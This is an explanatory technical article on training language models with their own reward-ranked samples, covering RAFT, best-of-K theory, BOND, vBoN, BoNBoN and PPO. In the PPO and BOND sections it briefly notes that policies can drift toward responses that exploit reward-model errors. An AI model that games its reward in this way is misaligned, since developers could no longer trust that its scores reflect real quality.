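# Fine-tuning language models on their own reward-ranked samples

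## How a language model is trained on scored responses

Fine-tuning on reward-ranked samples is a family of methods for improving a language model with its own output. The model generates several responses to each prompt, a program or a second model scores each one, and further training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers apply these methods after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from the internet and other large collections. They use them to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve results in mathematics and programming. Several of the best-known versions date from 2023, when researchers wanted methods that needed less computation and were more stable in training than the reinforcement learning used to train ChatGPT.

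### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

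Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Viewed this way, the model is called a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.

A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, often too small for a computer to represent accurately. Practitioners therefore replace the product of the token probabilities with the sum of their logarithms, which is the log-probability of the response. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response. Sums are also easier to differentiate than products, as Lambert notes in *Course Prereqs*,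 the opening slides of a course on training language models, and training relies on differentiation. Each additional token adds a negative term, so a long response has a lower log-probability than a short one even when every token is equally predictable. A method that compares responses by log-probability must therefore correct for length, or it will favour short responses.

To generate text, software draws tokens from the distribution one at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws tokens other than the most likely one. The model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Temperature divides the raw scores before that conversion and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature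 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Temperature matters to any method that needs several different responses to one prompt, because at a very low temperature the responses are nearly identical.

Entropy measures how varied a policy's responses are. It is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the responses that the policy generates: zero for a policy that always gives the same response, large for one that spreads its probability over many. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy has moved from another, usually from a saved reference copy:

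$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ stands for an average over responses drawn from $\pi$. There are too many possible responses to go through, so software averages the log-ratio over a sample. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and swapping them changes its value. With the new policy first, as here, the divergence is large when the new policy often generates responses that the old one almost never would. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), who introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning under that name in *RAFT*, prefer this order because it discourages responses that were close to impossible for the initial model.

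### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

The simplest way to change the distribution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone supplies prompts together with responses worth imitating, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses. In the usual notation it minimises the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over only the tokens of the response, so the model uses the prompt as context but isn't trained to predict it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this training as the first step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

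Such a dataset is expensive, particularly where only experts can write a good response, and it covers very few of the possible responses. Dong and colleagues cite the theory of learning from fixed data, according to which a model can compete with the best possible policy only if the data capture every step that policy might take. There are far too many possible responses for any collection of demonstrations to come close to this. In addition, the model continues human-written text during SFT, but afterwards it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) discuss this mismatch as exposure bias in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. SFT can teach factual reliability and safety if the examples display those qualities well enough, but the loss has no term for them and treats every demonstration as equally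 good.

A model can write far more responses than any team of contractors, but it needs an external way to distinguish the good ones from the bad.

### Where the scores come from

The number that scores a response is its reward, and it has two main sources. One is a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number. It learns from comparisons, since people find it easier to agree on which of two responses is better than on a mark out of ten. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For each pair, training minimises

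$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other. The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability: equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Only differences enter the formula. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 on one prompt need not mean a better response than a reward of 1.0 on another. Ranking responses within a single prompt, as most of the methods below do, avoids that comparison.

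Reward models make many mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that predicted the preferences of the contractors who had supplied the training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. There was little room to do better, since the contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, but training a policy against such a model still optimizes it for an approximation of human preferences.

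The other source of reward is a verifier, a program that checks a response against a known correct answer. In mathematics it compares the final result, and in programming it can run the code. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a verifier replaces the reward model. A correct response receives a fixed positive reward, and any other response receives 0. Fluent prose does not affect the score, but the method works only where someone can state in advance what counts as correct. A verifier also gives all correct responses the same score regardless of quality, and a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number receives the full reward.

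### Reinforcement learning with PPO

Ouyang and colleagues put their reward model to use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The aim is a policy whose own responses earn a high average reward without drifting far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. Without that penalty, training can push the policy towards odd responses that the reward model scores too highly. The reward cannot serve as an ordinary loss, because it arrives once for a whole response and no gradient can pass back through the random sampling of tokens. Policy-gradient methods instead generate a response, score it, and multiply the gradient of its log-probability by its *advantage*, a measure of how much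 better it did than expected. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm behind InstructGPT, keeps four models in memory. The policy generates responses, and a frozen reward model scores them. A frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy taken after SFT, supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. A critic trains alongside the policy and predicts at each token how much reward the response will go on to earn. PPO computes the advantage by comparing the outcome with that prediction. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists these four models as the minimum for the standard method. PPO also limits the size of each update. A token stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has moved past a narrow band around 1 in the intended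 direction.

People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But training with PPO is demanding, partly because of the critic. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that when the policy and critic are the same size, the critic accounts for half of the arithmetic in a PPO step, excluding text generation. On eight A100 graphics processors, a step took a median of 582 seconds, including 151 seconds to update the critic. Freezing an already trained critic and also using it to compute the reward cut the step to 421 seconds and freed 9.4 gigabytes of memory on each processor. PPO also has many settings to tune. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training from ranked responses, lists the size of updates, the design of the reward and the estimation of advantages among them.

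The simpler methods of 2023 were designed to avoid holding so many models in memory. Dong and colleagues generate, score and train in separate stages, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, while Yuan and colleagues need one or two. Reinforcement learning has since come to need less memory too, which weakens their objection to it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no critic because it scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt, and adds that many recipes for training reasoning have switched off the KL penalty. A recipe that uses GRPO without this penalty, and a verifier instead of a reward model, needs only the policy in memory.

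### On-policy and off-policy training

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as a person, a different model or an earlier version of the same one. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy. PPO is very nearly on-policy, but it often takes several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's textbook, records a looser usage in preference research, where samples from the checkpoint at which training started still count as on-policy. The strict sense is more useful for methods that sample in rounds, because it draws attention to how outdated the samples become before the next round.

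The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that off-policy responses can show a model how to do things it would not yet do reliably by itself. On-policy responses improve the model in the situations that its own writing leads to.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests fairly directly how much staleness matters. The goal was to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. Both versions of the training sampled eight responses to each question, kept the correct ones that stayed within 3,500 tokens, and ran SFT on them. One version kept drawing new samples from the current model. The other collected a fixed dataset and trained on it for one pass, and did this for seven rounds. Both used the same number of questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained the first way soon wrote much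 shorter responses and stayed accurate. When trained the second way, it shortened its responses only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy. Since both versions selected responses by the same rule, the age of the samples is the likely cause of the difference, at least for this model and task.

The result does not hold for every algorithm. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports a simple off-policy method that matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation, and needs fewer samples because it can reuse old ones.

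### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Write $K$ for the number of responses sampled per prompt, here four, and let a reward model score them:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| A: correct, short and in plain words | 2.1 |
| B: correct, but full of technical terms | 1.4 |
| C: clear, but wrong (the sky reflects the sea) | 0.3 |
| D: about the weather | −1.0 |

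Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) would run SFT on A and discard the other three responses. RRHF (Yuan et al.) would also train on A, and add a loss that pushes the model's probabilities for the four responses into the order A, B, C, D. GRPO would compare each reward with the group's average of 0.7, then make A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

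## Best-of-K selection as a target for training

In the example of the blue sky, response A won because it had the highest reward of the four samples. Four new samples might have produced a different winner. Over many repetitions, the winners form a probability distribution, and Dong and colleagues interpret RAFT as a policy that learns from this distribution in each round. Several later methods approximate the same distribution in other ways. The formula for this distribution gives the result that any of these methods would achieve if training worked perfectly.

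### The distribution of the winners

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the base model, which generates K samples independently, and let $F(y)$ be the share of its responses to the prompt that score no higher than $y$. The best of the K samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all K do, which happens with probability $F(y)^K$. That is the cumulative form of the best-of-K distribution. The probability of $y$ itself follows by subtracting the cases in which all K samples score strictly lower. With $F_{<}(y)$ for the share of responses that score strictly lower than $y$,

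$$\pi_K(y \mid x) = F(y)^K - F_{<}(y)^K$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with finitely many possible responses, provided that no two have the same reward.

Suppose a model can give only three responses, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The values of $F$ are 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Their fourth powers are 0.240, 0.656 and 1, and the successive differences, starting from 0, give the best-of-4 distribution. The last column shows the results of the same calculation for K = 16.

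| Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.240 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.416 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.344 | 0.815 |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.81 |

Best-of-4 more than triples the probability of the top response. The middle response is still selected most often, because 66% of sets of four samples don't include the top one.

The win rate is the probability that the best of K samples beats one ordinary response from the base model. If we draw K + 1 samples and set one aside as the ordinary response, each is equally likely to be the best. The one set aside is therefore the best with probability 1/(K + 1), so the win rate is K/(K + 1).

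The KL divergence from the base model takes one more step. If every single response is very unlikely, the subtraction above becomes a derivative, and best-of-K multiplies the probability of $y$ by $K F(y)^{K-1}$. At K = 8 the very best responses become eight times as likely, while a median response keeps only 6% of its former probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since $\log F$ averages −1/K over the winners, the result is

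$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

| K | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 0.970 | 2.50 |

Both formulas assume that there are no ties. A tie occurs when two different responses score the same or when the model generates the same response twice. With ties, the formulas give only upper bounds. Much of the literature treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs. The divergence for that model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as K increases. In the three-response example, the true divergence of best-of-4 is 0.47 instead of 0.64, and the win rate is 0.74 instead of 0.80 if a tie counts as half a win.

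The KL formula's error is negligible for long, open-ended responses. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2K(K − 1)δ. The error can be large for prompts with one obvious response. When Google's Gemma 9B was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at a K of about 20.

A verifier gives only two scores, so ties are common. If ties break at random, best-of-K returns a correct response with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the pass rate, and the correct responses keep their relative probabilities. With K = 8, a pass rate of 25% rises to 90%. The KL divergence of the best-of-K distribution from the model's original distribution is at most $\log(1/p)$ for any K, which is 1.39 when $p$ is 25%.

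The average reward also rises more and more slowly with K. For rewards between 0 and B, Dong and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le K} r(x, y_i)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}$$

The number itself is of little use because the last term is larger than the whole range of the reward when K is 8 or more. The square root of log K is more informative. For example, if rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 8 samples is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is only 2.07 above it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence. This is nearly the same relationship, since the divergence is close to log K − 1 for large K.

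Another option is to sample until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold, a rule Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a share $w$ of the base model's responses reaches the threshold, the win rate is $1 - w/2$ and the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$. A threshold that 30% of responses reach has the same divergence as best-of-8, 1.20, but a win rate of 0.85 instead of 0.889. Rewind-and-repeat treats all responses above the threshold alike, while best-of-K still favours the better ones.

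### What repeated rounds add

Suppose training worked perfectly, so that after one round the model's responses followed the best-of-K distribution. In the next round, $F^K$ replaces $F$, and the winners have the cumulative distribution $(F^K)^K = F^{K^2}$. By the same argument, T rounds of best-of-K are equivalent to one round of best-of-$K^T$ from the original model. Two perfect rounds of best-of-4 therefore give the best-of-16 column of the table, where the top response has probability 0.815.

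Iteration reduces the number of samples needed. Two rounds of best-of-4 need eight samples per prompt, while a single equivalent round needs 16. Five rounds need 20 instead of 1,024. Iteration also offsets the diminishing benefit of a larger K, because each round adds the same amount to the logarithm of the effective number of samples. Dong and colleagues give this diminishing benefit as their reason for working in rounds.

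Repeated rounds concentrate probability on whichever response ranks first. In the example, the top response has a probability of 99.9% after the third round. The entropy of the distribution rises from 0.80 in the base model to 1.07 after one round, then falls to 0.50 and 0.01. It rises at first because the base model gives the same poor response 70% of the time, and the first round shifts probability to the other responses. The size of the reward margin doesn't affect these probabilities, which would be the same if the top reward were 1.01 instead of 2. A response that the base model never generates has zero probability after every round.

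*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-K training, without any restraint, converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, this policy generates only top-scoring responses. The paper also analyses a version that mixes the winners' distribution with the current policy and the original model after each round. With suitable mixing weights, this version converges to a compromise that stays near the original model.

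In practice, training falls well short of best-of-K selection. In Dong and colleagues' run with K = 8 at a temperature of 0.85, the final policy had an average reward of 2.18 after many rounds, whereas best-of-8 from the starting model had reached 2.91. A single round of perfect training would have matched that 2.91. SFT trains the model on one winning sample for each of a limited number of prompts, and the model has to generalise from those to the rest of the distribution.

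### Comparison with the KL-regularised optimum

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This reweighting is known as exponential tilting. Like best-of-K, it multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Its factor depends on the reward's size, while best-of-K's depends only on the reward's rank.

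In the three-response example, tilting with β = 0.896 has the same average reward as best-of-4. It gives the responses, from worst to best, probabilities of 0.312, 0.272 and 0.416, compared with 0.240, 0.416 and 0.344 for best-of-4, so both the worst and the best response are more likely under tilting. Tilting also has a lower KL divergence, 0.42 instead of 0.47, because it minimizes KL divergence for a given average reward. If the top reward rises from 2 to 10, tilting with the same β puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the top response, while best-of-4 does not change. Ignoring the margin is sensible if the reward model's scale means little, but it discards useful information if a reward of 10 does mark a far better response.

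Best-of-K nevertheless solves a KL-regularised problem with a different reward. Writing the factor $F^{K-1}$ as $\exp((K-1)\log F)$ shows that the best-of-K distribution is an exponential tilt with reward $\log F(y)$ and β = 1/(K − 1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues derive this equivalence in *BOND* (2024), and Dai and Du use it in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) to place best-of-K among other sampling methods. The penalty weakens as K grows, from β = 1/7 at K = 8 to β = 1/31 at K = 32.

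The logarithm makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding excellent ones. Moving a response from the bottom 1% to the bottom 2% raises it by as much as moving the response from the median to the very top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with the insensitivity to scale, makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

On the original reward scale, the match is only approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, a matching β that for large K is close to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log K}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If rewards are normally distributed, tilting shifts their mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the best of K lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$ above the mean, so equating the two gives that β. By this rule, going from 8 samples to 32 lowers β by less than a quarter. Dai and Du explain that choosing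 among the K responses at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, instead of always taking the best, approaches exponential tilting as K grows.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest win rate against the base model at a given KL divergence. This policy is another tilt of the base model, by $\exp(cF(y))$, where the constant $c$ sets the divergence. Best-of-K comes within one percentage point of the optimal policy's win rate at the same KL divergence for every K, and the gap is largest at K = 2. This is the best argument for using best-of-K as a training target. However, the result applies to win rate, which counts narrow and decisive wins equally, and Gui and colleagues accept that another goal would be better where rewards have an absolute meaning.

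Beirami and colleagues computed the best-of-K and tilted distributions for a model with three responses. They found that the two distributions could be far apart even though their curves of win rate against KL divergence were almost the same.

### Training towards the whole distribution

A system that uses best-of-K to answer users must generate K responses to every prompt. Training can move that computation to an earlier stage by teaching the policy to produce, in one attempt, what selection would have returned. The simplest way is SFT on the winners, which minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi)$ and, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, would reach the best-of-K distribution exactly. Three methods from 2024 keep this target but use the formula for $\pi_K$ to train on more than the winning text.

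**BOND.** Best-of-N Distillation, by Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions, called the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-w)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi) + w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_K)$$

The first term is large if the policy rarely generates responses that often win, and its gradient is the same as that of SFT on the winners. The second term is large if the policy often generates responses that rarely win. Its gradient is a policy gradient with the reward $\log F$ and the penalty 1/(K − 1), so the policy also learns from its own poor samples. To estimate $F(y)$, the program samples additional responses from the base model and counts how many score no higher than $y$.

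Sessa and colleagues tested the weights on XSum, a collection of news articles to summarise. They used a T5 language model, set K to 8, and drew 16 samples for each estimate of $F$. An equal mixture of the two terms reduced both divergences. It raised the reward quantiles of the policy's summaries about as much as the second term alone did. The first term alone, which is SFT on winners, raised them less.

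Further runs updated the base of the comparison every 1,000 steps, so that the policy kept distilling best-of-2 or best-of-4 from a recent version of itself. These runs continued to improve after runs with a fixed K of 4, 8 or 16 had levelled off, but both kinds of run had about the same reward quantiles at equal KL divergence. Iteration had moved the policy further along the same curve of reward against KL divergence, as the identity predicts.

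The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt, one from the policy and two from an anchor, which is a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. SFT uses the better of the two anchor samples. The policy's own sample gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of them and 0 otherwise. The value −log 16 is chosen so that a median response, which loses to both anchor samples a quarter of the time, has an average reward of −log 2, the value of $\log F$ at the median.

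On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, did with any of four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 1. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models, which shows that the method works at production scale, although many other things also affect a released model's quality.

**vBoN.** Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only the second of BOND's two terms. They minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_K)$, and they show that the negative of this divergence is never less than

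$$(K-1)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log F(y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This has the form of the ordinary RLHF objective with $\log F$ in place of the reward, so existing PPO software can optimise it. K is only a number in the formula, so a larger K requires no more samples. The extra computation comes before training, when the program estimates $F$ from a fixed set of samples. In one test, 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on a single A100 processor and gave a policy competitive with those from larger sets.

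The first experiment trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. Amini and colleagues pooled the results of four fine-tuning methods at many settings and kept the points that no other point beat on both reward and KL divergence. Half of these came from vBoN, whether they measured average reward or win rate. The second experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with K = 100. vBoN clearly outperformed PPO with the ordinary reward at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and performed about as well at 0.75 and 1. Actual best-of-100 selection was better than every trained policy.

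**BoNBoN.** Gui and colleagues save both the best and the worst of the K samples for each prompt. One part of their loss is SFT on the best. The other compares how far training has raised the log-probability of the best response $y_b$ and of the worst response $y_w$, and pulls the difference towards a fixed number:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - (K-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{k}\right)^{2}$$

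The number is the average difference under the true best-of-K distribution, about 18.2 for K = 8, so it needs no tuning. The second part does not work well alone because it constrains only the difference. Training can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the worst one falls further. The lost probability then moves to other responses, which Gui and colleagues found tended to be very long. The SFT part prevents this by keeping the best response likely.

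The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and on summarisation with K = 8. An off-the-shelf reward model judged the results. At a given change in response length, BoNBoN had higher win rates than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO and a close relative, IPO, matched BoNBoN's win rate only at settings that changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. SFT on the best of 8 improved only marginally on the base model.

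These results conflict with those of Amini and colleagues, who found that BoNBoN supplied only a few per cent of the unbeaten points in the film-review test and became much worse at higher temperatures in summarisation. Each group found its own method best, using different tasks and models. The methods' design may also matter, since BoNBoN learns from a fixed set of samples, while vBoN uses PPO and so keeps scoring the current policy's responses. Both groups found that SFT on the winners performed poorly, but they tested only a single round of it. Their finding therefore does not show how it compares with RAFT, which samples new winners from each improved model.

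Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed to reach the target or changed how the target uses ranks. Yang and colleagues replace the logarithm of the win rate, which repeated best-of-K implicitly maximises, with the win rate itself. When the KL penalty is weak, the two objectives have almost the same solution, and the win rate is easier to estimate from samples. They report results competitive with or better than J-BOND's, with less computation for sampling and training.

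*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses another property of ranks to compute the normalising constant of an exponential tilt, which is usually impossible because the constant sums over all possible responses. When there are no ties, the quantile $F(y)$ of a random response from the base model is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model, so using $F$ as the reward makes the constant exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The ideal log-probability ratio between the new policy and the base model is then known for every response, and training can fit it by regression on single responses instead of pairs. The target is the tilt by $\exp(cF)$, with $c = 1/\beta$, that Gui and colleagues proved optimal for win rate.

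*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) instead trains the policy for a system that will draw K samples and select among them, so only one of the K needs to be excellent. It weights each sample's gradient by $K F(y)^{K-1}$, with $F$ now measured against the current policy. At K = 8, the top sample counts 8 times, one at the 90th percentile 3.8 times, and the median sample 0.06 times. This favours rare high rewards over a reliable average, and the paper accepts that the model will be less coherent on average. The tradeoff makes sense only if something can pick out the best response when the model is in use.

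## Reward-ranked fine-tuning, step by step

RAFT is older and simpler than BOND, vBoN and BoNBoN, and it trains only on the winning text. Dong and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released it in April 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it the same year.

### One round of training

RAFT usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. It then repeats the following round:

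1. Draw a batch of $b$ prompts from the training set.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy, and score them.
3. Keep the response with the highest reward for each prompt and discard the other K − 1.
4. Run SFT on the $b$ winners. The updated model generates the responses for the next round.

In symbols, round $t$ starts from the parameters of $\pi_{t-1}$ and minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \pi(y_i^{*} \mid x_i), \qquad y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{k \le K} r(x_i, y_{i,k}), \qquad y_{i,k} \sim \pi_{t-1}(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

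The reward affects this loss only by determining which responses are used for training. After that, training is the same as on human demonstrations. Dong and colleagues' main experiment used 2,048 prompts per round, and supervised fine-tuning made two passes over the highest-reward response to each prompt. With K = 32 responses per prompt, the policy generated 65,536 responses per round, and about 3% of them were used for training.

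The first version of the algorithm instead generated one response to each prompt, ranked the whole batch together and kept the top 1/K. The final version retains this as a variant called global ranking, which needs fewer samples but works only if rewards are comparable between prompts. Rewards from a reward model usually aren't. For example, if a reward model gives about 5 to any polite answer about cooking and about 1 to even a good answer about a legal dispute, global ranking would fill the training set with answers about cooking.

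Ranking within a prompt avoids this, and it also makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. Adding 10 to every reward, doubling them all or applying any other transformation that preserves their order leaves the same samples ranked highest. PPO is more sensitive to such changes because it multiplies gradients by quantities computed from the rewards themselves. To keep PPO stable, Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every reward so that the starting policy scored about zero, which made no difference to RAFT. They also found that their reward model was overconfident when it predicted a strong preference, but this error doesn't affect RAFT as long as the order is right.

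The drawback is that every prompt contributes exactly one winner, and all winners count equally. If the model had sampled only responses C and D in the blue-sky example, RAFT would have trained it to say that the sky reflects the sea.

### Batch size, K, temperature and the KL term

The batch size $b$ determines how stale the samples become. With a small batch, the model that generated the responses is only a few gradient steps behind the one being trained. A large batch requires fewer switches between generating and training, but the samples become staler. If a single batch covers the whole training set and there is only one round, RAFT reduces to the one-off SFT on winners that did poorly in tests by Gui and colleagues and by Amini and colleagues.

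A larger K makes selection stricter. Dong and colleagues obtained final rewards of 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329 with K = 8, 16 and 32. The SFT model started at 0.772, so training with K = 8 raised the reward by 1.41, and generating four times as many samples added only 0.15 more. Their main run, also with K = 32, reached 2.294, so settings other than K can change the reward by about half as much as doubling K does.

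One of those settings is temperature. Raising it makes the K responses differ more, so the best of them stands further above the average, but it tends to lower the average. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also sharpens the model's output distribution, whatever the reward. SFT on samples drawn at 0.85 teaches the model to behave at temperature 1 as it previously did at 0.85, and each further round lowers the effective temperature again. Five rounds of perfect training would be equivalent to a temperature of 0.44, even if the program picked its winners at random. Part of the change in a RAFT-trained model can therefore come from this sharpening rather than from selection.

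The last setting is an optional KL penalty. RAFT subtracts it from the reward before ranking:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the earlier example, responses A and B about the sky had rewards of 2.1 and 1.4. Suppose that earlier rounds have made A 55 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of 4, while B has a log-ratio of 0.5. With β = 0.25, the penalty lowers A's reward to 1.10 and B's to 1.28, so B ranks first and training stops reinforcing A. The penalty makes the scale of the reward matter again. If all rewards were ten times larger and β stayed the same, A would rank well above B.

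The penalty is weaker here than in PPO, where it changes the gradient of every response. In RAFT it can only change which of the K responses is selected. It has no effect in the first round, because the policy and the reference model are identical. In later rounds, if all K responses are far from what the reference model would produce, SFT still makes one of them more likely.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared RAFT with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) at several values of β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that has no critic and instead measures each response against the average reward of the others. They used a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and two responses per prompt. At β = 0.1, the two methods ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25,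 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further. The penalty therefore restrained the policy less well in RAFT, probably because a large β also disturbs the ranking on which RAFT depends.

### One model in memory at a time

The stages of a round can run as separate programs, so the policy doesn't have to be in memory while the reward model runs, or while the reference model runs if there is a KL penalty. The policy is then loaded again for training. Only the training stage computes gradients, which take up a good deal of memory.

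Dong and colleagues trained two reward models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, which predicted human preferences on validation data with 75.8% and 81.7% accuracy respectively. PPO ran out of memory with the larger model on eight 48-gigabyte A40 GPUs because their software had to load the policy and the reward model together. They therefore used the smaller reward model for both methods, although RAFT could have run with the larger one.

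The training stage needs only text, so the responses can also come from a stronger model, from people or from the same model with a better prompt, though this makes the training off-policy. The method also works for image generators. Dong and colleagues used it to restore Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to produce good images at a resolution of 256 by 256, and Anil, Haque and colleagues later showed that this kind of selection can implicitly maximise a reshaped reward with a KL penalty in such generators.

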